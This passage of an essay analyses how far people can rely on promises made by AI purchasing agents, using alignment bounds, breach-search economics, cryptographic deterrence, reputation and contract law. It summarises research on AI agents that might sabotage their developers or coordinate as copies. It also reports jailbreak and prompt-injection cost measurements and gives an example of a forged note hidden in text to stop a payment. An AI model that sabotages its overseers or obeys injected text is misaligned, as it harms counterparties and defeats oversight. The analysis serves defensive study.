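Averages are also central to work on training AI systems to do what people intend. In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed focusing on a special case he called low-stakes alignment. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, only average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to gather new data and retrain the system. If the system starts to behave badly, its developers can correct it before anything irreversible happens.

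The formal version considers a system that makes T decisions in a row and compares it with an aligned model, meaning one that decides as people intend. It uses three quantities:

- T is the number of decisions.
- ρ is the most that any single decision can matter, measured as the largest difference in expected value between two possible outputs, assuming that all later decisions are aligned.
- k is the delay in learning, counted in decisions. (It has nothing to do with the keep rate.) The developers can train the system on everything up to decision t before it makes decision t + k.

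The goal is for the total value over T decisions to fall short of what the aligned model would achieve by at most a constant multiple of ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero as decisions accumulate.

Christiano starts with a sequence in which every decision is aligned, then replaces the aligned decisions with the system's actual ones, one at a time from first to last. Each replacement changes the expected value by the difference between the aligned output and the actual one at that step, which is at most ρ. These changes add up to the total shortfall. The developers can then train on the differences as they arise. They don't have to predict which odd contexts will come up, because an unfamiliar context lowers the expected value by at most ρ each time until the next round of training takes it into account.

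The sum is an exact identity. A bound that grows with √T is also a standard theorem for this kind of continual training, but only if the loss function is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false bottoms where training can get stuck) and the aligned model used for comparison stays fixed. Neural networks don't have convex loss functions. Christiano argues heuristically that something similar should hold for them anyway, because any difficulty in finding good weights would limit the aligned model too, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. He treats k = 1 in detail and expects longer delays to work similarly. He also assumes at first that the developers can measure the value of each decision exactly, but acknowledges that in practice they can't.

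For the purchasing agent, ρ is 100, the difference to the supplier between being paid and not being paid. Suppose the developer retrains the model after every 100 orders and the unknown constant is 1.

| Orders (T) | Bound on the total shortfall | Bound per order |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10 |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 1 |

At 10,000 orders the bound is useless, since no order can cost more than 100 anyway. It becomes informative only when T exceeds k², and even at a million orders it allows a shortfall as large as the supplier's entire gain. A developer whose model handles hundreds of millions of transactions might benefit from such a guarantee, but a single workshop would not. The bound is also useless if ρk, the damage possible before the next retraining, is large compared with everything at stake. This is true for the supplier that would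 lose its factory, where ρ is 10 million.

The training signal must also count the supplier's loss, and somebody has to report the unpaid invoice. If the developer instead rewards the agent for the workshop's profits, retraining will teach it to keep the money.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) allows for an imperfect signal. If training leaves a fraction ε′ of decisions wrong, the bound gains a second term, ρε′T, which grows in proportion to T and so stays constant per decision. With ρ = 100 and ε′ = 2%, it comes to 2 per order, the same running cost as in the portfolio of 10,000 promises. A supplier with a margin of 10 per order can afford that indefinitely.

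Buhl and colleagues consider an agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Continued training keeps the agent's error rate below some ε, and they assume pessimistically that each remaining error does as much harm as possible. The company is safe if sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent could commit in one run at that error rate. This reasoning fails if errors can build up across runs, so the company resets the agent and its data centre after each run. They admit that copies of one system might still coordinate without communicating, and they don't think current techniques can support a strong argument of this kind.

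### Promises with a stated probability

Researchers who design cooperating software agents have for decades used promises that allow for some failures. *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty* (Durfee and Singh, 2015) gives the example of an agent that can promise an analysis within two minutes with probability at least 0.95, or within one minute with probability 0.5. The human operator prepares to use the result if the agent makes the first promise, and starts her own analysis as a backup if it makes the second. Both promises are useful to her because she knows how likely each is to be kept.

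On their definition, an agent faithfully pursues such a commitment if it follows a policy that would, in expectation, bring about the promised result with at least the stated probability. In another of their examples, a robot opens a gate for a person by flicking a switch that works 70% of the time. At least one of two tries succeeds with probability 1 − 0.3² = 91%, so a robot that has promised to open the gate with 90% probability must be ready to try twice, even if a crowd gathers and makes waiting unpleasant. The robot has kept its commitment even if both tries fail.

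This suits a stateless model, which can commit only through its policy. One important difference is that the robot always does what it undertook to do, and the remaining 9% is due to chance in the switch, whereas the purchasing agent is itself at fault when it fails to pay 2% of the time. The supplier's losses are the same either way, but a party that chooses when to fail could treat the 2% as an allowance and use it to avoid paying for the largest orders.

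In *Efficient Querying for Cooperative Probabilistic Commitments*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) ask which probability the parties should choose. They define a commitment as a deadline and a minimum probability of meeting it. For a fixed deadline, they prove that the recipient's value, plotted against the probability, is a series of straight segments that never get less steep as the probability rises. The supplier's decision is a simple case. Below the reliance threshold of 90%, it declines to deal and gains nothing, and above the threshold it gains 1 per order for each extra percentage point. The provider's value never rises with the probability and falls more and more steeply, because each extra point restricts its choices more than the last.

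The keep rate that is best for the two parties together is therefore often below the highest one possible. Suppose that raising the rate from 90% to 98% costs the workshop 1 per order, and raising it from 98% to 99.9% costs 3 more, perhaps because stricter rules make the agent hold back payments it should release. The first step is worthwhile because it gains the supplier 8. The second gains the supplier only 1.9, which is less than it costs the workshop, so the two together are better off stopping at 98%.

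Instead of stating a probability, other contracts let either side withdraw by paying the other a penalty fixed in advance. Sandholm and Lesser (2001) study these agreements in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*. In one example, a buyer expects to find the same service elsewhere for between 0 and 100, and a seller expects another customer to offer between 0 and 110, with every value in each range equally likely. The buyer won't agree to a binding price above 50 and the seller won't accept one below 55, so no binding contract is possible.

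They can agree on a price of 52.5, with a cancellation penalty of 30 for the buyer and 20 for the seller. The seller decides first and cancels if its other offer exceeds about 87. Otherwise the buyer cancels if it finds the service for less than 22.5. On average the buyer now pays about 45.8 instead of 50, and the seller receives about 61.7 instead of 55. Only about 61% of these contracts survive, but both sides prefer them to having no contract. People soon put the idea to practical use, including in a Mitsubishi electronic market for recycling construction waste in Japan.

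The calculation depends on each side knowing how likely the other is to receive a better offer. Durfee and Singh object that the recipient of such a promise usually can't tell how likely the agent making it is to pay the penalty and leave, because the recipient doesn't know enough about that agent's goals and prospects. An accurate stated probability would give the recipient that information.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) applies a definition of this kind to language models. It treats a contract as a condition on everything that happens while the parties carry it out. The parties' policies comply if together they satisfy the condition with probability at least 1 − ε. In ContractSim, the paper's simulation of catering and similar supply contracts, ε is 0.05, which allows for spoiled ingredients and lost deliveries but not for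 the deliberate breaches that the tested models often committed. The 95% threshold applies to the whole contract, so if a contract requires five deliveries, each needs a success rate of about 99%.

Bhardwaj and colleagues separate hard rules from soft ones. They require that, with at least a stated probability, the agent obeys the hard rules at every step and repairs any large departure from the soft ones within a set number of steps. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) also recommends stating safety requirements as probabilities, for example that an agent will access data without authentication with probability below 0.01. Only one of the studies it covers does so, which suggests the practice is still rare for agents built on language models.

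### Counterparties who are always let down

An average can be high even when the same people bear all the failures. Suppose the 10,000 promises go to 10,000 suppliers, and the agent always pays 9,800 of them and never pays the other 200, whose invoices are in a language it handles badly. The keep rate is 98%. The 9,800 gain 98,000 between them and the 200 lose 18,000, so the total is still 80,000. But those 200 suppliers should never have relied on the agent.

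A high average keep rate, A, guarantees a high keep rate for large groups. By the same reasoning as for single contexts, a group that makes up a share s of the business has a keep rate of at least 1 − (1 − A)/s. When A is 98%, any group with at least a fifth of the business therefore has a keep rate of 90% or more. Smaller groups can fall below 90%, and a group with 2% of the business can have a keep rate of zero.

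Defenders of the average can reply that consistent failure is easy to detect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that good average performance is of limited value if users can't anticipate failures, and one of their consistency measures would expose this pattern. It scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. An agent that pays every supplier 98% of the time scores 0.92. One that always pays some suppliers and never pays others scores 1, because its behaviour towards each supplier never varies. If an agent has a perfect consistency score but an average below 100%, it always fails some suppliers, and the developer can find out which. A supplier in that group can also find out after one unpaid invoice, at a loss of 90, and stop dealing with the agent.

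That works less well if every other customer uses the same model, because a supplier whose invoices confuse it may have nowhere else to sell. Researchers call this situation algorithmic monoculture. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examines it in a simulated labour market where firms screen job applicants with the same model or with different ones. The worry is systemic exclusion, in which an applicant whom one firm's model misjudges gets the same result everywhere. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a related result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker separately and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

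A better reply is to change the standard slightly. *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making* (2017) considers an agent that doesn't know which of several possible environments it is in, and requires it to meet the promised probability in every one of them. Chance failures within an environment are acceptable, but a good result in one environment can't make up for a bad one in another. For suppliers, the keep rate would have to exceed the threshold for every group identifiable in advance, such as each language or each size of firm. This standard is worst-case across groups and average-case within each group. It protects the 200 suppliers without requiring the agent to withstand every document a searcher could write. But someone has to list the groups, and the standard doesn't protect any group that nobody has thought of.

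### When ordinary business changes

The average also depends on D, the distribution of contexts in ordinary use. D changes over time, for example when the workshop finds new suppliers, changes its software or starts buying abroad. A keep rate of 98% last year is evidence about last year's contexts, and the rate may be different in this year's.

If a fraction d of an agent's ordinary use shifts to different contexts and the agent fails in all of them, its average reliability falls by at most d. With a threshold of 90%, an agent at 98% can tolerate a shift of up to 8% of its use, while an agent at 91% can tolerate only 1%. This is a good reason to want an average well above the threshold, even when nobody is looking for a breach.

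Larger shifts call for monitoring. Suppose the 10,000 orders are spread over a year, at 200 a week, and a software update makes the agent miss every payment. The supplier then loses 18,000 a week instead of earning 1,600. If someone notices after one week and reverses the update, the supplier still expects to make about 60,000 over the year. If the fault lasts four weeks, almost all of the expected gain is lost. How quickly someone corrects the fault therefore matters as much here as it does in Christiano's bound, where retraining corrects for change.

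However, retraining replaces the policy, which was all that backed the promises still outstanding. A supplier that accepted an order because of one version's record may find that another version decides whether to pay. If the developer retrained only to correct failures, the new version will probably be more reliable, but it may also have changed in ways nobody intended, and the old version's average reliability can't rule this out. The supplier can reduce the risk by keeping the time between promise and payment short, or by asking the workshop to use the same version until it has paid for the order.

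## The case for counting what it costs to find a breach

Real searchers have to pay for their attempts, which may be noticed. A third view is therefore that a commitment should be judged by the worst context that is worth the expense and risk of finding. A worse context may exist, but if finding it costs $50,000 and the breach would bring in $100, nobody who is after money will look for it.

Security engineers have long measured systems by their work factor, the effort needed to break them. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) want to measure language models in a similar way. Safety tests usually report how often attackers get a model to break its rules within a fixed number of attempts. A test that allows ten attempts gives the same failing score to a model that breaks on the first attempt and one that breaks on the tenth. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that attackers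 look for a return on their investment, so developers only need to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, not impossible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the largest AI companies, seems to take a similar view. Its draft rating scheme, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, grades each way around a model's safeguards partly by how easy it is to discover.

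### When searching pays

Whether a single try is worth making depends on five quantities:

- p is the chance that the try produces a breach.
- G is the prize, meaning what the searcher gains from a breach. (Earlier, G was the counterparty's gain from a kept promise.)
- c is the cost of the try, such as the fee for running the model. (It no longer stands for a context.)
- d is the chance that somebody detects the try if it fails.
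- F is the penalty for a detected try, such as a fine or lost business.

The try brings in pG on expectation and costs c. With probability (1 − p)d it fails and somebody notices, which costs the searcher F. Searching therefore pays only if

pG > c + (1 − p)dF.

Each attempt to find a breach in a stateless model has the same chance of success, so if the first attempt loses money on average, making more attempts of the same kind does too.

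Suppose p = 0.001, G = $10,000, c = $0.05, d = 0.01 and F = $1,000. On average, a try brings in $10 and costs $0.05 + 0.999 × 0.01 × $1,000 = $10.04, so searching loses slightly more than it gains. If nobody can detect failed tries (d = 0), each try costs only 5 cents. The searcher then needs 1,000 tries on average and spends about $50 to win $10,000, although the model and its worst context are the same as before.

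Dividing the right-hand side by p gives the smallest prize that would justify a search, which one could call the price of a breach:

(c + (1 − p)dF) / p.

Finding a breach costs $10,040 with detection and $50 without. A counterparty can compare this cost with G, the amount a breach would be worth to someone. A searcher can reuse a wording that works, so G includes the gain from every promise that wording breaks before the developer corrects the fault. Quick corrections therefore make searching less attractive.

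Detection also helps against searchers who ignore the penalty, if it ends their search. Suppose the company running the model closes a searcher's account the first time it notices a failed try. The search then ends in either a breach or a detection, and the chance that it ends in a breach is p/(p + (1 − p)d), or about 9%. Without detection, a searcher who made 3,000 tries would have a 95% chance of finding a breach.

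This view is sometimes as demanding as the strict one, because some bad contexts are very easy to find. Someone who wanted to stop the purchasing agent from paying might think right away of faking a note from a colleague saying that the supplier had waived payment. Once someone with a motive can put text in front of the agent, the agent fails this standard too.

### Cheats who fear detection

Cryptographers reached a similar middle position in secure multiparty computation, where parties compute something from their private data without revealing it. For example, two companies might want to find out which of them bid higher without disclosing either bid. Researchers traditionally assumed either a semi-honest adversary, which follows the protocol but tries to learn extra information from the messages it receives, or a malicious one, which may do anything. Protocols against semi-honest adversaries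 were fast but suitable only for parties that more or less trusted each other, and most protocols against malicious adversaries were too slow to use.

In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Aumann and Lindell proposed a third kind of adversary, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat only if it can avoid being caught. They thought this described many companies, politicians and diplomats well, because the embarrassment of being caught would be too damaging for them. Their definition requires the honest parties to detect any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, a number between 0 and 1 called the deterrence factor. An attempt may still succeed, and the risk of detection doesn't deter an adversary that doesn't mind being exposed.

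Two simpler definitions did not work. The first considered only adversaries whose messages look like an honest party's, so it offered no protection against someone willing to run a one-in-a-million risk of exposure. The second required the honest parties to catch any cheating adversary with probability at least ε. No protocol could meet this requirement with ε = 1/2, because a party that cheats in only 1% of runs can be caught in at most 1% of them. Under the final definition, if a strategy can lead to a successful cheat with probability p, the honest parties catch it with probability at least εp (journal version, Aumann and Lindell, 2010).

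Aumann and Lindell built their protocol from an older one by Andrew Yao, which is secure only against semi-honest adversaries. In Yao's protocol, the sender encodes the computation as a scrambled circuit, and the receiver runs the circuit without being able to read it. A dishonest sender could scramble a different computation, perhaps one that reveals the receiver's bid. Aumann and Lindell therefore have the sender prepare several circuits. The receiver picks all but one at random, has the sender open them, checks them and runs the remaining one. A single false circuit goes undetected only if it is the one left unopened, so the chance of catching it, ε, is 1/2 with two circuits and 9/10 with ten.

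The simplest version of the covert protocol uses two circuits and takes about twice the work and communication of Yao's protocol. The journal version uses three circuits for ε = 1/2 because it also guards against cheating with the inputs. The covert protocol's work is proportional to the number of circuits, while one of the best protocols against malicious adversaries at the time needed work proportional to a security parameter of at least 680. The ratio between these numbers is only a rough guide to running times, but it explains why people might accept a guarantee of catching half of all cheats.

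How large ε has to be depends on what a cheat keeps after being caught. In the strongest of Aumann and Lindell's three definitions, it learns nothing. It then gains G with probability 1 − ε and loses F with probability ε, so cheating does not pay if

ε > G / (G + F).

For a prize G of $10,000 and a penalty F of $1,000, the probability of catching the cheat, ε, must exceed about 91%. In a weaker definition, the cheat keeps what it has learned even if the others catch it, so deterring it requires εF > G. With these figures, even certain detection is not enough. Aumann and Lindell compare the weaker definition to letting bank robbers keep the money when the police catch them.

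The search in the earlier example also has a roughly 91% chance of ending in detection, so noticing only one failed try in a hundred deters a searcher about as well as a protocol that catches 91% of cheats. This is because someone attacking a reliable model usually fails many times before succeeding, and each failure is another chance to be noticed. When the penalty makes up most of the cost, halving p is about as good as doubling d.

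### Evidence to show a judge

In the original covert model, an honest party that catches a cheat may be unable to prove it to anyone else. Cryptographers extended the model in 2012 so that the honest party also receives a certificate, which it can publish or take to court. The certificate reveals nothing about the honest party's private data, and a dishonest party can't forge one to frame an innocent party. The protocol is almost as fast as the original. Since a lawsuit or public disgrace is worse than the anger of one business partner, the penalty F is larger and a smaller ε is enough. If the penalty rises from $1,000 to $100,000, the required ε falls from 91% to about 9%. By the simple circuit count, the number of circuits needed then falls from twelve to two.

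Ordinary logs are weaker evidence. A workshop may accuse its supplier of sending 500 variants of an invoice to confuse the purchasing agent, but the workshop wrote the log itself and could have invented messages. Its case would be stronger if the supplier had to sign each message digitally, because outsiders could then check that the messages were real. But a signature proves only who sent an invoice, and an odd invoice may be an honest mistake.

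False alarms limit the penalty too. Suppose that monitoring flags 1% of searchers' failed tries and 0.01% of honest messages, and that one message in 10,000 comes from a searcher. A million messages then include about 100 tries by searchers, and monitoring flags about one of those tries and about 100 honest messages. Nobody could fairly fine a customer $1,000 for a single flag. Repeated flags are much better evidence, because a searcher can expect about ten flags in 1,000 tries, while an honest customer can expect 0.1 in 1,000 messages. But waiting for repeated flags gives the searcher more time. If the company closes an account at the third flag instead of the first, the chance of a breach before then rises from 9% to about 25%.

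### Who can search unseen

Detection is most realistic when a company hosts the model and knows who its users are, because the host has a record of earlier runs that the model lacks. For its Astra models, OpenAI describes checks that run after the event, safeguards that can use context from several conversations, and stricter treatment of accounts it considers higher risk. It also trained GPT-6 Astra to be able to refuse a wider range of requests OpenAI considers dangerous when they come from flagged users. For a flagged searcher, p may therefore fall as the search goes on, whereas the repetition formula assumes that it stays the same. But these measures are meant to prevent dangerous misuse such as hacking, and a host has much less reason to watch for customers trying to avoid paying for machine parts.

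The price of a breach depends heavily on who is searching. The figures below assume 5 cents a try.

| Searcher | Chance of detection (d) | Penalty (F) | Price if p = 0.001 | Price if p = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified customer of a hosted model | 1% | $1,000 | $10,040 | $100,490 |
| Anonymous user who can replace a closed account for $5 | 1% | $5 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Anyone with a private copy of the model | 0 | none | $50 | $500 |

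Users can run private copies of a model when its developer publishes the weights. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, explains why such models are hard to protect. Users can switch off any extra monitoring, and the developer can't patch copies it doesn't host. Davies (2025), who leads the institute's team of test attackers, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

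A closed model isn't fully protected from private practice either. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that attacks developed on one model can work on another, which lowers the attacker's costs. Suppose that practice on an open model raises the chance of success against the hosted purchasing agent from 0.1% to 10% per try. Each try is then worth $1,000 and costs about $9, including the risk of the penalty. Monitoring that was just good enough before is now far too weak, even before the attacker sends the agent a message.

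Deployers can also search their own models for a breach, and they are the hardest to catch. At 5 cents a run, the workshop could spend about $5 rerunning the purchasing agent until it refuses to pay, and save $100. The supplier sees only the final decision. If an outside company hosts the model, that company could sign a receipt for each run, and the supplier could ask to see all the receipts for its order. But the workshop could rerun the agent under a different order number, or on a private copy if the weights are public. The cost of searching therefore gives the supplier little protection against a dishonest deployer. Escrow would protect the supplier better, as would a penalty on the workshop for non-payment, regardless of why the agent refused.

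### What a breach has cost in tests

The best evidence on how hard it is to find a breach comes from attempts to get models to give dangerous help that their developers have forbidden. A model's refusal to give this help resembles a purchasing agent's commitment never to pay more than a certain price, because both are supposed to hold no matter what the other side writes. But developers also protect these models with filters and monitors that an ordinary purchasing agent may not have.

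AISI's expert testers looked for a general way round the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. They needed 10 minutes for the first system and more than 7 hours for the second, about 40 times as long. They succeeded with both, as they had with every other system they had tested. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented this as an improvement between model generations. That conclusion is somewhat too broad, because the comparison covered only two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI described progress as much more limited for some systems and for other kinds of request.

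If an expert's time costs $150 an hour, the price of finding a breach rose from about $25 to just over $1,000. That would be enough to protect a single $100 order, but not a thousand such orders that depend on the same model. AISI also found almost no relationship between how capable a model was and how well it resisted attack, and concluded that resistance came mostly from the effort developers put into defences. Developers can therefore make breaches more expensive, but they have to choose to do so for each kind of behaviour, and routine commercial promises are unlikely to be a priority.

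In 2026 the institute's testers took six hours to find a general way round GPT-5.5's safeguards against malicious hacking, The Decoder reported. That is slightly less than the 2025 figure, which was for a different kind of misuse. OpenAI updated the safeguards after the test, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

The research nonprofit FAR.AI has estimated in dollars what it costs to find a breach. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the results for four models that FAR.AI tested in the same way in July. An attack counted as successful only if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area. Finding a successful attack cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that an attacker using its tools would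 have to spend more than $14,000 to find one.

These prices are for an attacker who puts in little effort, and FAR.AI found that expertise sometimes multiplied the number of successful attacks tenfold. The approach's most serious weakness is that a more skilled attacker might break the two strongest models for much less than $14,000. A test of a language model can only show how much the methods tried so far have cost, whereas Aumann and Lindell could prove that their protocol catches every kind of cheat with probability ε.

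Gray Swan, an AI safety company, tested a situation closer to the purchasing agent's. Attackers hid instructions in material that an agent had to read, much as a supplier might hide them in an invoice. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. The attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

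If every attack had the same independent chance of success, p would be about 0.16% for the Google model, the most resistant, and 17% for the Nvidia model, the least resistant. This assumption is crude, since some scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others, but it allows a rough estimate of the cost. At 5 cents a try, and leaving out the work of writing the attacks, both models would be cheap to breach if nobody were watching, at about $32 for the Google model and 30 cents for the Nvidia one. With a 1% chance of detection and a $1,000 penalty, the cost of an undetected breach would rise to about $6,500 for the Google model, but the Nvidia model would still be cheap to breach at about $48.

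### Cheaper searching with AI

An obvious objection is that AI will search for breaches at ever lower cost. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method of getting round the safeguards of the best-defended systems. In December it published results from a simulated company network that it had spent five months building and had expected to withstand every model released in 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

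Breaking into a network is a different task from getting a model to break a promise, but both involve trying things until something works. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the institute switched off the models' safeguards against hacking for this test. The public versions may therefore be less useful to an attacker. The institute's test networks have also tended to make searching easy. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the networks used earlier in the year had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Costs measured under such conditions have d = 0.

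Cheaper tries greatly reduce the price of a breach when the search is private, but barely change it when the search is monitored. If the cost of a try falls from 5 cents to half a cent, the price of a breach on a private copy falls from $50 to $5. The identified customer's price falls only from $10,040 to $9,995, because almost all of it comes from the risk of the penalty. A higher chance of success per try is a bigger threat. If AI raises that chance from 0.1% to 1%, the identified customer's price drops to about $1,000. AI might also make tries look more like ordinary business, which would reduce d.

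Developers can use the same tools to search their own models first. OpenAI runs automated attacks on its models and checks that each new model resists the attacks that worked before. In one set of requests for forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AI can also read logs far more cheaply than people can, which should increase d. But a developer has to find every easy way to cause a breach, while a searcher needs only one.

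It is hard to say which side will gain more, and prices may rise or fall quickly. After the December test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as out of date. A supplier that waits a week for its money can probably rely on a recent estimate of the price of a breach, but one that waits a year should leave a wide margin. If the price might fall tenfold in that time, a promise is safe only when breaking it would bring in less than a tenth of today's price.

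## The case for relying on reputation and law

Suppliers ship goods on credit to firms with fallible clerks because those firms want to stay in business and a court can make them pay. People who favour backstops, the arrangements outside a model that punish or compensate for a breach, would treat AI agents the same way. They accept that the model is unreliable in some contexts and that someone may find one with little effort. But they think the supplier is safe enough if a person or firm with something to lose is held responsible for the promise.

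### Who has something to lose

The run that withholds the payment ends within seconds, so nobody can punish it. The workshop could put a threat into the context, but the effect of that text would depend on the model's policy. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) write in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that it is unclear how reliably language models would respond to the threats and social norms that hold people to their contracts.

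The incentive has to apply to the developer, who trains the model, or the deployer, who controls what the model sees and whether a person checks its refusals. If a missed payment costs the workshop more than it saves, the workshop has a reason to test its agent and no reason to rerun it hoping it will refuse to pay.

It is disputed whether the deployer or the developer should be liable. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes how each could be liable under US law. A deployer may be liable for choosing an agent carelessly, for supervising it carelessly, or because the agent was acting on the deployer's behalf. A developer may be liable for a defective product. The argument for making developers pay is that deployers often can't spot a defect in a model or change how it works. But developers can't foresee every use, and may refuse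 to take on a risk they can't estimate. Gabison and Xian expect deployers and developers to divide the risk by contract once courts and legislators have made clear who bears it by default. The supplier cares less about how they divide it than about whether either of them can pay.

### What a reputation is worth

Suppose the workshop places one order per period and earns an extra profit v in each period because suppliers trust it with credit. A profit of 1 in the next period is worth δ today, where δ, the discount factor, is a little less than 1. Breaking one promise brings the workshop a one-off gain g. With probability d, suppliers learn of the breach and never give it credit again. (Earlier, d was the chance that somebody detects a failed try.) The workshop then loses v in every later period, which is worth

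δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ)

today. It does better to keep the promise if

g ≤ dδv/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.95 and v = 10, the right-hand side is 190 if suppliers always learn of a breach and 95 if they learn of half. The workshop saves 100 by not paying, so it pays in the first case but not in the second. It breaks even when d is about 53%. The condition is the same if the workshop plans to break every promise until somebody notices, because each breach brings the same gain and puts the same future business at risk.

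A supplier always notices when it hasn't been paid. The chance that the workshop's reputation suffers is lower, because other suppliers may not hear about the missed payment, or may believe the workshop when it blames the software. Breaches of some other promises, such as a promise to keep the supplier's designs secret, are also harder to notice.

The discount factor also has to reflect the chance that the workshop closes. If that chance is 10% per period, δ falls from 0.95 to 0.855, and the largest gain that a reputation can outweigh falls from 190 to 59. A workshop in financial trouble is therefore risky to deal with, even if its agent has an excellent record.

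### Paying extra for honesty

The condition fails if v is zero, as it may well be in a competitive market. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, studied firms that promise high quality to customers who can't check it before buying. They assumed that no court would enforce the promise, but that if a firm cheated one customer, all customers would know by the next period. Even that isn't enough to keep firms honest, because competition pushes the price down to the cost of production. A firm then earns nothing extra on future sales, so it loses nothing when customers leave. Customers who understand this won't pay for promised quality, so nobody supplies it.

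A higher price solves the problem because the firm then earns a premium on each future sale, which it would lose by cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money". A firm stays honest if its profit from one period of cheating is less than (1 + r)/r times its profit from one honest period, where r is the interest rate. This is the condition above with d = 1, written with an interest rate instead of a discount factor. At an interest rate of 5%, (1 + r)/r is 21.

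The premium attracts competitors, but they can't win customers by cutting the price, since a lower price would show that they had too little to lose. Instead, they spend the money on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as a logo, an expensive sign or advertising. This spending acts as collateral for the promise. By the same reasoning, a supplier should be wary of a customer that has just set up a purchasing agent under an unknown name, and may reasonably offer an established one better terms.

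Klein and Leffler's argument depends on a condition that software makes harder to meet. A cheating firm will want to sell as much as it can before customers find out, so at an interest rate of 5% the premium deters cheating only if the firm can't expand its output by more than about 20 times. Klein and Leffler thought this condition was easy to meet, because a factory's costs rise steeply when it tries to grow that fast. But a deployer can run a thousand copies of a purchasing agent as easily as one, and order from a thousand suppliers on the same day. By not paying, it would gain up to 100,000 and lose future business worth 190. Suppliers can limit this gain by asking for prompt payment and sharing information about how much credit a customer already has.

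### Forgiving honest lapses

In Klein and Leffler's model, both sides know exactly when a firm will cheat, so a breach surprises nobody. An agent that pays 99% of the time will surprise its suppliers even if the workshop is entirely honest. If a supplier leaves for good after the first missed payment, the relationship will last 100 orders on average. At 9 per order and the same discount factor, the supplier gives up future business worth about 170 to it by leaving, even though the missed payment may have been an accident.

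A shorter punishment can deter just as well. Refusing credit for 15 periods costs the workshop 102, slightly more than the 100 it saves by not paying. Resuming credit as soon as the workshop pays the 100 it owes plus, say, 10 for the delay costs even less. The workshop would rather pay 110 than lose future business worth 190, and it then gains nothing from a deliberate breach. The supplier usually can't tell an honest lapse from a refusal that the workshop obtained by rerunning its agent, so it should forgive the workshop only when it pays, whatever the excuse.

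This reply is limited because forgiveness works only while d, the share of breaches that suppliers discover, is high. If suppliers discover half of all breaches and demand 110 for each one they discover, a dishonest workshop pays 55 per breach on average but saves 100, so breaching is still profitable.

### Money instead of performance

Contract law also protects the supplier. When a party breaks a contract, courts in common-law countries usually order it to pay enough damages to leave the other party as well off as if the promise had been kept. They seldom force anyone to carry out the promise itself. A supplier that is still owed 100 can sue for that amount plus interest.

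Damages reduce the reliability that the supplier needs. Let e be the chance that it brings a claim and collects the money, and D the amount. Its expected loss from a breach falls from L to L − eD, and the reliance threshold becomes

k > (L − eD) / (G + L − eD),

where G is again the supplier's gain from a kept promise. With G = 10, L = 90 and D = 100, and leaving out legal costs, the threshold falls as follows.

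| Chance of collecting damages (e) | Expected loss from a breach | Reliance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90% |
| 50% | 40 | 80% |
| 80% | 10 | 50% |

A good court can therefore make an unreliable agent acceptable, but it may not deter the workshop from breaching. A breach is unprofitable if g < eD, where g is the workshop's gain from the breach, e is the chance of enforcement, and D is the damages. Damages for an unpaid bill are barely more than the bill, so any real chance of escaping the claim makes non-payment profitable. If e is 50%, damages would have to exceed 200 to deter a workshop that saves 100 by breaching.

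Reputation can make up the difference. If suppliers learn of half of all breaches and courts enforce half of all claims, a breach costs the workshop 95 in lost business and 50 in damages on average. Neither amount alone would deter the workshop, but together they exceed the 100 it saves by breaching.

The law deliberately tolerates some breaches. Suppose the supplier has promised parts to the workshop for 100, and they are worth 130 to the workshop. A hospital with a broken scanner then offers 180. The supplier can sell to the hospital, pay the workshop 30 in damages and keep 150. The workshop is no worse off, and the parts go to the buyer who values them more. Economists call this efficient breach. The damages resemble the cancellation penalties that Sandholm and Lesser studied, except that a court sets the amount after the breach. An agent that always kept its commitments would have delivered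 the parts to the workshop, where they were worth 50 less.

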